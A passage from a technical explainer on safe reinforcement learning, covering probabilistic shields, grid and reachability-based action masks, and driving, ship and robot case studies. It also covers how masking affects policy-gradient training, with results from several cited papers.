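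This rule always allows the safest action, so the mask is never empty, but it may allow very dangerous actions. In state 3 it allows both moves, since both are certain to lead to a violation. But if the safest action carries no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk.

The definition in the 2018 paper counts violations at any future time, which causes another problem in this example. Whatever the agent does, enough moves in a row will eventually go the wrong way to take the system to state 4. Every action therefore has a val of 1, and the shield blocks nothing. For this reason, Koenighofer and colleagues often limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, and suggest basing the limit on the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

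A threshold also removes the strict method's guarantee that no violation ever happens. Each check shows only that the agent could keep the risk low from then on, but the agent may instead take the same permitted risk repeatedly. With ε = 10%, it can keep moving forward from state 1 and back from state 2. Each round trip has a 10% chance of ending in state 3, so the chance of ending up there within ten trips is about 65%.

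A stricter approach would track the risks the agent has already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues say that such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a more scalable method with a strict guarantee on the total probability of a violation if the safety dynamics are known.

The strict search requires only a list of possible outcomes, while a probabilistic shield also requires their probabilities. Jansen and colleagues estimate how other agents behave by counting how often those agents make each move in similar, smaller environments. These estimates can be wrong. If the real chance of a wrong move in the five-state example were 20%, "forward" from state 1 would carry a 20% risk, but a mask built from the mistaken estimate with ε = 10% would still allow it.

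The extra risk can be worth accepting. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a drone delivering a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. They calculated the risk over 20 steps and compared thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 0%, the drone took a long way round. At 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them than an unshielded drone did. The 3% and 5% agents learned faster and earned more reward than both the 0% agent and the unshielded one. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

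### How the cost grows

The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as the designer adds variables. A train with 200 possible distances and 20 possible speeds has 4,000 states. Two such trains have 16 million combined states, and three have 64 billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states but say real applications may need far more.

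A safety model can be much smaller than a full model if it leaves out features that don't affect safety. In the environments used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), some paths earn a reward only the first time the agent takes them. A full model has to record which rewards remain, and 50 rewards give about 10¹⁵ combinations. The remaining rewards don't affect safety, so the safety models left them out and were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. In the game *Pac-Man* and a warehouse task, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

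Distance and speed are continuous, so a designer using this method has to divide them into cells. The model must include every cell the system could reach from any point in the current one. Suppose the cells for the train are 1 m by 1 m/s, and the train is in the cell from 41 to 42 m and 9 to 10 m/s. Every train in this cell can safely accelerate for one second, since even at 10 m/s that takes only 40.75 m of clear track.

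After accelerating, the train is between 30.5 and 32.5 m from the end point, at 10 to 11 m/s. It may therefore be in the cell from 30 to 31 m. That cell also includes the state 30 m from the end point at 11 m/s, which is a dead end because the train would need 30.25 m to stop. The program has to delete the whole cell, so it forbids accelerating from the original cell, even though no train starting there could have reached the dead end.

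A mask computed on a grid is safe if the cell transitions include every transition the real system can make. However, it may forbid some safe actions, and the program may find no safe action in a state where one exists. Smaller cells reduce this problem but require more computation. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 8 with three.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives computation times for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's state is its two position coordinates and its heading, all subject to small disturbances. The cell counts below follow from the cell sizes and a visible area 2 units wide.

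| Cell width (position, heading in radians) | Approximate number of cells | Time to build the model | Time to compute the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 | 15,700 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | 34,900 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

The finest grid has about four times as many cells as the coarsest and takes about six times as long in total. These times are for a problem with only three state variables, run on a personal computer. Koenighofer and colleagues also cite a grid-based shielding method by Brorholt and colleagues, who have since proposed transforming the state space before dividing it into cells to make the computation more efficient.

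### Rules that change while the system runs

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a forbidden region. Computing a new mask from scratch at every step is slow, and there are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to prepare a mask for each in advance. Even the coarsest grid used by Corsi and colleagues divides the visible area into 400 position cells, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of obstacles.

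Each cell has a mask computed in advance, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that all the corresponding masks allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example if one mask allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The software therefore runs the deletion search again, which is faster than starting from scratch because the masks have already removed many transitions.

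The robot must also be able to move safely from one mask to the next. The software treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so each mask keeps the robot inside the area it could see when the software computed that mask. If a newly seen obstacle would leave the robot with no allowed action under the next mask, the robot keeps using the old mask until a new one allows an action in its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has an action available, provided it starts with a mask that allows an action and the obstacles don't move.

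In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, updating the mask took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. The robot sometimes got stuck but stayed safe. The shield corrects actions after the agent chooses them, but the same computation also gives a mask.

In the model, the robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so updates that take seconds would be too slow for a real robot acting at that rate. If the obstacles were stationary, the robot could keep using the old mask while the software computes the next one, but if people were walking through the building, the old mask might no longer be safe.

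## Masks from reachable sets

A grid treats every state in a cell alike, and a program has to search the grid before it can produce a mask. Reachability analysis can instead start from the system's exact current state. For each candidate action, the software computes the reachable set (every state that the permitted disturbances could lead to) and keeps the action only if the whole set is safe and the system can stay safe afterwards.

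### Checking one action

Suppose the train's acceleration and braking can each differ from the commanded rate by up to 0.1 m/s². If the train accelerates for one second from 10 m/s, it travels 10.45 to 10.55 m and reaches 10.9 to 11.1 m/s. In the worst case, it then brakes at only 1.9 m/s² and needs 11.1²/3.8 = 32.42 m to stop. The mask can therefore allow acceleration at distances of 10.55 + 32.42 = 42.97 m or more, compared with 40.75 m for a train without disturbances.

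This calculation uses an invariant set found beforehand, the states with d ≥ v²/3.8. Without such a set, the software can keep predicting until the train has stopped before the end point, since those stopped states form a safe terminal set. The table shows a train that starts 45 m from the end point, accelerates for one second and then brakes.

| Time | Distance left | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m | 10 m/s |
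| 1 s | 34.45 to 34.55 m | 10.9 to 11.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 24.30 to 24.70 m | 8.8 to 9.2 m/s |
| 4 s | 9.70 to 11.30 m | 4.6 to 5.4 m/s |
| 6 s | 2.70 to 6.30 m | 0.4 to 1.6 m/s |
| 7 s | 2.03 to 6.26 m | 0 m/s |

The range of distances grows from 10 cm to more than 4 m because a small error in the braking rate adds up over the whole stop. Every possible stopping point still lies before the end point, so the mask allows acceleration. The train carries out only the first second of the plan, then the software repeats the check from the newly measured state. If it can't verify a new plan, the train follows the braking part of the old one, which the previous check covered.

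Checking the state at the end of each second is enough for the train because it never moves backwards. A robot could pass through a thin wall between two checks, so its software has to compute reachable sets that cover whole time intervals.

### Testing whether one set lies inside another

A zonotope is a compact way to describe a reachable set. It consists of a centre point and a list of arrows called generators, and it contains every point that can be reached from the centre by moving along each arrow by between −1 and 1 times its length. One generator gives a line segment, and two that are not parallel give a parallelogram. If the equations of motion are linear, the software can compute the next zonotope by multiplying the centre and generators by a matrix, shifting the centre to account for the action, and appending a generator for each new disturbance.

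A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Several half-spaces together can describe a safe set with flat sides, written Cs ≤ q, where s is the state and each row of C and q gives one boundary. Krasowski and colleagues use the following test to check that a zonotope lies inside such a set:

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

Here c is the centre, the columns of G are the generators, and 1 is a column of ones. For each boundary, the test adds the largest change the generators can produce towards the boundary to the value at the centre, and compares the total with the limit. The bars denote absolute values, which are needed because a disturbance can act in either direction.

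For a train that accelerates from 44 m out at 10 m/s, the centre is 33.5 m and 11 m/s. If the error in the acceleration stays constant for the second, there is one generator, −0.05 m and +0.1 m/s, since a train that accelerates harder ends up both closer and faster. The true safe boundary, d = v²/3.8, is a curve, so the engineer replaces it with straight lines on its safe side. Between 10.8 and 12 m/s, every state with 6v − d ≤ 34.1 is safe. That gives three half-spaces to test:

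| Half-space | Value at the centre | Added by the generator | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6v − d ≤ 34.1 | 32.5 | 0.65 | 33.15 | 34.1 |
| v ≤ 12 | 11 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 12 |
| −v ≤ −10.8 | −11 | 0.1 | −10.9 | −10.8 |

All three totals are within their limits, so the test allows acceleration. At 43 m, the first total would be 34.15 and the test would reject acceleration, although it is safe at 42.97 m or more. Replacing the curve with a straight line moves the threshold outwards by about 8 cm. An engineer could reduce this error by using more lines, each covering a smaller range of speeds.

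### Computing the invariant set

The train's invariant set follows from a formula, but for most machines, finding one takes an algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues used a 2023 method by Schäfer and colleagues that computes invariant sets for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances. The method also supplies a controller that keeps the system inside the set, and this controller can serve as the fallback. Krasowski's group tested masking, replacement and projection with these sets on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, and none of the three led to a safety violation.

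The algorithm describes the invariant set by its generators, but the containment test requires half-spaces, and converting between them takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. A zonotope with 20 generators has at most 40 sides in two dimensions, but it can have 31,008 flat faces in six, the number of state variables in the quadrotor model. Krasowski and colleagues say the conversion takes too much computation for larger systems and propose developing methods that work with the generators directly.

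Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is another way to compute the invariant set. It gives each state a value like the earlier v²/2B − d, which measured the overshoot under the best policy, but it also assumes the worst disturbance. For the train, the value becomes v²/3.8 − d, which is −3.7 m when d = 30 m and v = 10 m/s. The states with values of zero or below form the largest invariant set.

| | Set-based reachability | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability |
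|---|---|---|
| Shapes it can represent | depends on the chosen description; a zonotope has no holes or dents | any shape, including sets with holes |
| Growth in cost as state variables are added | polynomial for most descriptions | exponential |
| Numbers to store for six state variables | 126 for a zonotope with 20 generators | 10¹² with 100 grid points per variable |

Krasowski and colleagues estimate that the Hamilton-Jacobi method is practical for up to about four state variables, although it can handle larger systems that have a suitable structure. It is the better choice for a machine with few variables and an awkwardly shaped safe set. The train has only two variables, so either method would work.

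A single zonotope can't describe the free space around a pillar, because that space has a hole in it. Set-based software can instead check that the reachable set doesn't touch the pillar. The same approach works for moving obstacles if the software also predicts where they could go.

### Predicting other vehicles

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built a mask of this kind in 2020 for motorway lane changes. The agent chooses to move left, move right or stay in its lane. A planner turns each choice into possible paths up to 2.7 seconds long and adds full braking at the end. The software uses this braking, which the car never carries out, to check that the path ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

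A tool called SPOT predicts the area that each nearby vehicle could occupy, using traffic rules, such as the rule against driving backwards on a motorway, and limits on how vehicles can move. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 30 m/s and can brake at 11.5 m/s², the maximum rate in the paper. After 2.7 seconds, it could be anywhere from 39 m ahead, if it braked to a stop, to 81 m ahead, if it kept a constant speed. If it can also accelerate, the predicted area extends further. The mask allows an action if the agent's car stays clear of every predicted area throughout its path.

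The software checks the distance to the vehicle ahead and, for a lane change, to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. The driver behind in the current lane is responsible for keeping a safe distance. If no action passes these checks, an adaptive cruise controller keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A separate proof shows that this controller remains safe indefinitely.

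The mask depends heavily on the assumed limits. With a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s must be at least 21.6 m behind one at 25 m/s. The earlier example, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², required 57.5 m for the same two speeds. If rain limited both cars' braking to 6 m/s², the required distance would rise from 21.6 m to 32.5 m, so a mask still based on 11.5 m/s² would allow unsafe lane changes.

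The researchers trained and tested agents on recordings from the HighD motorway dataset. In each task, they removed one vehicle from the recording, and the agent had to drive from that vehicle's starting position to its final position, usually about 12 seconds later. They tried two neural networks, one with a memory of earlier observations and one without.

| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
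|---|---|---|
| No mask, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No mask, without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Mask, with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Mask, without memory | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The collision figures leave out crashes the agent did not cause. Recorded vehicles can't react to the agent, so some drove into the back of its car. The masked agents drove at about the same average speed as the human drivers but were more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted areas left little free road. The human drivers sometimes followed other vehicles more closely than the safe distance, so the mask may have ruled out some routes they took.

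Agents needed one million training steps with the mask and three million without it. But each step took 5.46 seconds with the mask instead of 0.112, because the software had to plan and check paths for every action. Training with the mask therefore took about 16 times as long.

Removing the mask after training led to collisions in 23% of test tasks for the agent with memory and 27% for the one without. These agents had never experienced the dangerous situations that the mask prevented. Agents trained without the mask and then tested with it reached the goal in 87% of tasks and caused no collisions. Judging by these results, masking during training reduced the number of steps needed but did not produce a better final policy. In Kalweit and colleagues' experiments, masking only after training did much more harm.

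### City junctions

In 2022, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the mask to city driving. The agent chooses a lane, a direction at the next junction and one of seven accelerations, which gives 63 combinations. Each combination must pass a check on distances to other vehicles in the lanes the car uses and a check on crossing the junction. The junction check allows the car to enter only if no other vehicle could occupy the part of the junction the car will cross.

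A car that brakes to a halt at a junction might stop in the path of crossing traffic, so the software checks each action with two fallbacks. In one, the car brakes to a standstill, and in the other it accelerates out of the junction and then stops. If no action passes, the car carries out the fallback that the software verified with its previous action.

The researchers tested the mask on recordings from three junctions in Aachen, Germany. They also trained agents with only one of the two checks. For each agent, the table gives the share of test tasks in which it reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

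| Agent | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both checks | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the agent with both checks avoided causing collisions, but it reached the goal in less than a third of tasks. The lane check alone helped agents reach the goal at two of the three junctions. The junction check caused most of the drop in completed tasks because it ignored right-of-way rules. A car with priority had to wait until every other vehicle was too far away to enter its path, even if those vehicles were required to stop.

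Adding right-of-way rules would let the mask allow more actions, but its guarantee would then depend on other drivers giving way. The tests also excluded pedestrians, cyclists and a more complex junction, where the agent mostly stood still because the model lacked traffic lights and signs.

### Collision rules at sea

Ships have to follow international collision rules that depend on how two vessels meet. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translate these rules into temporal logic and use them to build a mask. The agent normally chooses from seven accelerations and seven turning rates. The mask depends on which rule applies:

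| Situation | Actions the mask allows |
|---|---|
| No risk of collision | all normal combinations of acceleration and turning rate |
| The other vessel must give way | keep the same course and speed |
| The agent's vessel must give way | turns that begin a verified avoidance manoeuvre |
| Emergency | the emergency controller's action |

When the agent's vessel has to give way, it must turn by at least 20° within 40 seconds so that the other crew can recognise the manoeuvre. The software searches for action sequences of up to 200 seconds that keep the vessels apart and end with them no longer on a collision course. It assumes that the other vessel keeps its course and speed, as the rules require when it is being overtaken or has priority at a crossing. When vessels meet head-on, both must turn right, so this assumption makes the agent turn further than necessary.

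Detecting when the other vessel is not following the rules requires set-based prediction. The software computes everywhere that vessel could be over the next 180 seconds, assuming a maximum acceleration of 0.045 m/s² in any direction and a top speed of 10 m/s. Under that acceleration limit, the vessel could end up as far as 729 m from where it would be at constant speed and course. If its possible positions overlap the path the agent would follow at constant speed and course, the emergency controller takes over.

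In simulated tests on critical encounters, the masked agent always followed the formalised rules, never collided, and still reached its goal at a high rate. Agents without a mask often broke the rules and collided even after training, including those whose reward encouraged them to follow the rules.

The proof covers compliance with the formalised rules but doesn't rule out collisions. The international rules require a vessel in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but don't define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their emergency controller does so. Its record of no collisions comes from simulations.

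The method also covers only two vessels. With three, the rules may require a vessel to keep its course for one neighbour and turn for another. No mask can satisfy both. Krasowski and Althoff argue that regulators need to resolve such conflicts before autonomous ships can operate commercially.

### Using prediction to choose among safe actions

A safety check can show that several actions are safe without showing which is most useful. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses prediction to choose among the safe actions. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of its environment and updates its value estimates from simulated transitions. The shield replaces actions after the agent chooses them, so it is not an action mask. It also needs an existing safety controller.

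At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe for a set number of steps, N. If not, it does the following:

1. It copies the agent's value estimates for the states within reach.
2. It simulates moves through those states, replacing any unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied estimates.
3. It chooses an action using the updated copy, usually the one with the highest value.
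4. It checks that action again and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The safety guarantee comes from the last check and holds even if the simulated rewards are wrong. The prediction is meant to improve the choice of action.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world and then placed new obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With the predictive shield, it still got stuck in a loop when N = 0, but when N = 1 it found a way around the obstacles without retraining.

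Looking further ahead shortened the routes slightly but increased computation time. With N = 1, routes averaged 6.2% longer than the shortest possible and each step took 1.15 seconds to compute. With N = 2, they averaged 4.6% longer and each step took 1.76 seconds. These are long computation times for a grid with at most 49 cells.

In a second test, a gate on the learned route was closed until the third time step. The simple shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be the fastest option. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent should have taken the other route, which the predictive shield could do.

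The shield may not find the best route when obstacles move. A safe prediction would have to include every cell an obstacle could enter. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the grid.

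## Training a policy through a mask

A mask keeps the agent safe whatever it has learned, but it also affects what the agent learns. The agent gets no experience of blocked actions, and the training algorithm must account for their being unavailable. How it does this depends on whether the agent picks from a list of actions or from a continuous range.

### Masking a list of actions

A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. To mask an action, the software replaces its score with minus infinity before applying the softmax. The action then has a probability of exactly 0, and the remaining probabilities still add up to 1.

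Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO change the scores after each action. The size of the change depends on the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. With an advantage of 1, the gradient for the chosen action's score is 1 minus that action's probability, and the gradient for every other action's score is the negative of that action's probability. Suppose four actions have equal scores, the mask blocks the second, and the agent chooses the first.

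| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after masking | 1 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability without the mask | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability with the mask | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient without the mask | +3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Gradient with the mask | +2/3 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Huang and Ontañón show that the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's weights. In any state, masking replaces the scores of invalid actions with a constant and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the probabilities remain differentiable. The update therefore improves the masked policy, which chose the action.

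The software must apply the same mask when it chooses an action and when it learns from that action. PPO, for example, compares an action's current probability with its probability when the agent chose it. Suppose the policy gives four actions equal probability and the mask removes one. Each remaining action then has a probability of 1/3, but if the software recalculates without the mask, it gets 1/4. The action appears to have become 25% less likely, even though the policy hasn't changed. To avoid this error, the software can store each mask with its transition.

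When the mask allows only one action, the policy learns nothing from that choice, because the action's probability is 1 and the masked gradient is 0 for every action. For example, a train 30 m from the end point at 10 m/s can only brake, so the policy learns nothing about braking there, however often the train does it.

### Why penalties work less well

Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalising them as the number of invalid actions grew. Masking continued to work well but penalties did not, and some penalised agents struggled to find even their first reward.

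*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training without a mask can suppress valid actions. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". This action is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its score each time the agent tries it there. The network uses the same weights for every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, and by the time the agent arrives, it hardly ever chooses "descend".

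They prove a limit on the probability of such an action a in an unvisited state s\*, where it is valid:

π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

Here n is the number of actions, all equally likely at the start, and K is how far the updates so far have pushed the action down at s\* in total. With 43 actions, each starts with a probability of about 2.3%. Once K reaches 5.45, the probability of the pushed-down action at s\* is at most 0.01%.

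The proof assumes that the network's features, its internal description of each state, are fixed. Its two main conditions are that the invalid action is worse than some valid one in every state the agent visits, and that the features of s\* overlap with those of the visited states. The updates become weaker as the agent tries the invalid action less often, so the probability falls exponentially with K but not necessarily with the number of training steps.

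A common remedy, entropy regularisation, rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. It guarantees a minimum probability for every action, but that minimum can be far too small to matter. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.01 on the entropy term, the guaranteed minimum is e^(−10,000).

Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect in two computer games. In *Craftax*, which has 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. In a *MiniHack* corridor task with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door when next to one fell from about 9% to below 0.1%. When these actions were valid, agents trained with a mask chose them at least half the time.

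Most of the unmasked agents eventually recovered. The largest network scored 43.9 in *Craftax* without a mask and 45.6 with one, and in a simpler version of the game it did slightly better without a mask. Suppression therefore seems mainly to slow training, which matters if each training step takes place on a real machine.

The result applies less directly to safety masks. An invalid game action achieves nothing, but an unsafe action can earn more reward than the safe ones, like the unsafe branch worth +3 in the example from Kalweit and colleagues. Unless the penalty outweighs the extra reward, the first condition fails and training makes the unsafe action more likely.

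### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón found that their agents still behaved usefully when the mask was removed after training, but Zabounidis and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows average *Craftax* scores for Zabounidis and colleagues' largest network.

| Training | Score with the true mask | Score without the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not applicable | 43.9 |
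| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and a validity predictor | 48.8 | 43.2, using predicted masks |

Two smaller networks trained only with a mask also fell to −0.9. In the corridor task, masked agents scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the mask and 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Both findings can be true, because training never directly adjusts a blocked action's score in the states where it is blocked. That score depends on what the network has learned in other states, and whether it is low varies from task to task.

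The train's network would probably score accelerating too high at 30 m from the end point. Accelerating is a good choice farther away, so training raises its score there. At 30 m the mask blocks it, so the agent never experiences the result and nothing lowers the score. The agent may therefore still prefer to accelerate at that distance once the mask is removed. The motorway agents of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, which caused collisions without their mask, also had no experience of the actions it blocked.

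The validity predictor in the table is an extra part of the network, trained to predict which actions the mask would allow. Training it helps the network distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. The network's features for these two groups of states had a correlation of about 0.8 or more with masking alone, and about 0.4 with the predictor. Training gives more weight to the prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. Without this weighting, the score with predicted masks was only 21.2.

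The predictor was about 99% accurate. That may be enough for a game, but a single error can put a train in a dead end. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest using predicted masks on physical robots when the true mask is available only in simulation, although a robot that did this would lose the safety guarantee.

### Masking a continuous range

An agent that can pick any acceleration has no list of scores to change. Suppose the train is 38 m from the end point at 10 m/s and can choose any acceleration a between −2 and 1 m/s². After one second, it will be 28 − a/2 metres from the end point and moving at 10 + a m/s. With brakes of 2 m/s², it can still stop in time if

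(10 + a)²/4 ≤ 28 − a/2

This holds for values of a up to about 0.53, so the safe interval is −2 to 0.53 m/s².

The mask that Krasowski and colleagues proposed in 2023 rescales the agent's whole range to fit the safe one. If A is the full range and A_φ is the safe range, the system executes

ã = (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ)/(max A − min A) + min A_φ

With several action variables, the software applies the formula to each one separately. The method requires both ranges to be boxes, meaning each variable has its own fixed interval, and the two boxes must have the same centre.

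The train's full acceleration range is centred on −0.5 m/s². The largest safe interval with this centre runs from about −1.53 to 0.53 m/s², so the mask excludes full braking, the safest action available. The next table shows how the problem worsens as the train gets closer at 10 m/s.

| Distance to end point | Safe interval (m/s²) | Share of full range | Centred interval (m/s²) | Share of full range |
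|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | −2 to 1 | 100% | −2 to 1 | 100% |
| 38 m | −2 to 0.53 | 84% | −1.53 to 0.53 | 69% |
| 34 m | −2 to −0.18 | 61% | −0.82 to −0.18 | 21% |
| 30 m | −2 to −0.95 | 35% | none | 0% |

At distances below about 32.3 m, even the central value of −0.5 m/s² is unsafe, so no safe interval can be centred on it. The fallback then has to take over, even though at 30 m, for example, any braking rate from 0.95 to 2 m/s² would still be safe.

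For the train, the designer could drop the requirement for a shared centre, because the formula can also map the full range onto −2 to 0.53. With more than one action variable, the box shape can be too restrictive. For example, a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane has two thrusts. Their sum lifts it and their difference turns it. Suppose each thrust can vary over a range of 1.76 units, but the two may differ by at most 0.2. The safe combinations then form a diagonal strip, and the largest box that fits inside it, 0.2 by 0.2, covers only about 6% of its area.

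### Ray, generator and distributional masks

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three masks for safe sets that are not boxes. All three require the safe set to be convex, meaning the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. They also require a policy that samples actions from a probability distribution.

**Ray mask.** The software draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the action the network chose. It then moves the action along this line, shrinking its distance from the centre until the whole action range fits inside the safe set:

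aʳ = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)(a − c)

Here c is the centre of the safe set, λ_safe is the distance from c toward a to the edge of the safe set, and λ_all is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the full range. For the train at 38 m, c is about −0.73 m/s². A choice of 1 m/s² becomes 0.53 m/s², but −2 m/s² is unchanged, so the train can still brake fully.

The mask maps different choices to different executed actions, and this mapping doesn't depend on the network's weights. The gradient is therefore the same as for the original choice. If the network chooses 1 m/s² and the train accelerates at 0.53 m/s², the algorithm can learn as if the action had been 1 m/s². The mask works with any convex set whose centre and edges the software can compute. For a zonotope, finding the edge requires solving a small optimisation problem for every action.

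The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, with centre c and generators G. The network chooses a number β between −1 and 1 for each generator, and the system executes c + Gβ. For the train at 38 m, this is −0.73 + 1.27β, which covers the interval from −2 to 0.53. The number of generators must be the same in every state because the network has a fixed number of outputs.

If there are more generators than action variables, different values of β can produce the same action. Stolz and colleagues therefore derive a new gradient, assuming that the network samples β from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The gradient with respect to μ is

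Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(aʳ − c − Gμ)

The gradient depends on the action executed, not on which values of β produced it. If G is square and invertible, as it is for the train, this reduces to the usual gradient. The software also has to cut off values of β outside −1 to 1, because a normal distribution is unbounded.

A **distributional mask** sets the probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. It is the closest equivalent to setting a score to minus infinity. Suppose the train's policy is a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². About 53% of the probability lies in the safe interval, so the density there rises by a factor of about 1.9.

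The exact gradient includes a term for this rescaling, but the term is too hard to compute for zonotopes, so Stolz and colleagues leave it out. Omitting it can reverse an update. The masked policy's average action is about 0.12 m/s². If an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² does better than expected, the exact gradient raises the policy's mean because 0.3 is above that average. The simplified gradient lowers the mean because 0.3 is below the original mean of 0.5. Stolz and colleagues suggest that this simplification may explain why the policy learned slightly less well with the distributional mask.

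The three masks also differ in how much computation they require. The generator mask adds one matrix multiplication per action. The distributional mask samples each action by taking a random walk through the safe set, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of action variables. For a simulated walking robot with six action variables, training took about 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with no mask, 2.7 times with the ray mask and 170 times with the distributional mask.

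Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds for each. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. In the next two, a quadrotor had to stabilise itself in two or three dimensions. In the fourth, a walking robot had a limit on its total power, and exceeding it ended the episode. The replacement agent swapped disallowed actions for random allowed ones. The table shows average returns after training, where higher is better.

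| | Reach goal | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | too slow to test |

All the masks did better than no mask, but they clearly beat replacement only on the first and last tasks. The result on the first task may exaggerate the difference, because the replacement agent often reached the goal during training but usually failed in the final test, when its policy ran without random variation.

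Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement if the share of allowed actions is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, since masking had a large advantage there with only about 8% of actions allowed. One difference is that the robot's limit was the same in every state, while the safe sets in the other tasks varied by state.

The generator mask was the fastest of the three masks but did worse than the ray mask on the walking robot, where the network had to choose 36 values of β to produce six action values. Stolz and colleagues recommend the generator mask when its assumptions hold and the ray mask otherwise. None of the three masks can handle a safe set made of separate pieces, such as "steer left or right but not straight ahead".

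### Masking compared with replacement and projection

In their 2023 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues tested five algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor, using ten random seeds for each algorithm. TD3, SAC and one version of PPO chose actions from a continuous range, while DQN and another version of PPO chose them from a list.

Masking did well on the pendulum, but its results on the quadrotor were mixed. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on the quadrotor, averaged over the five algorithms. The table gives the average reward in test episodes for three of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better.

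| Method | PPO, continuous range | PPO, list of actions | TD3, continuous range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement with the fallback | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

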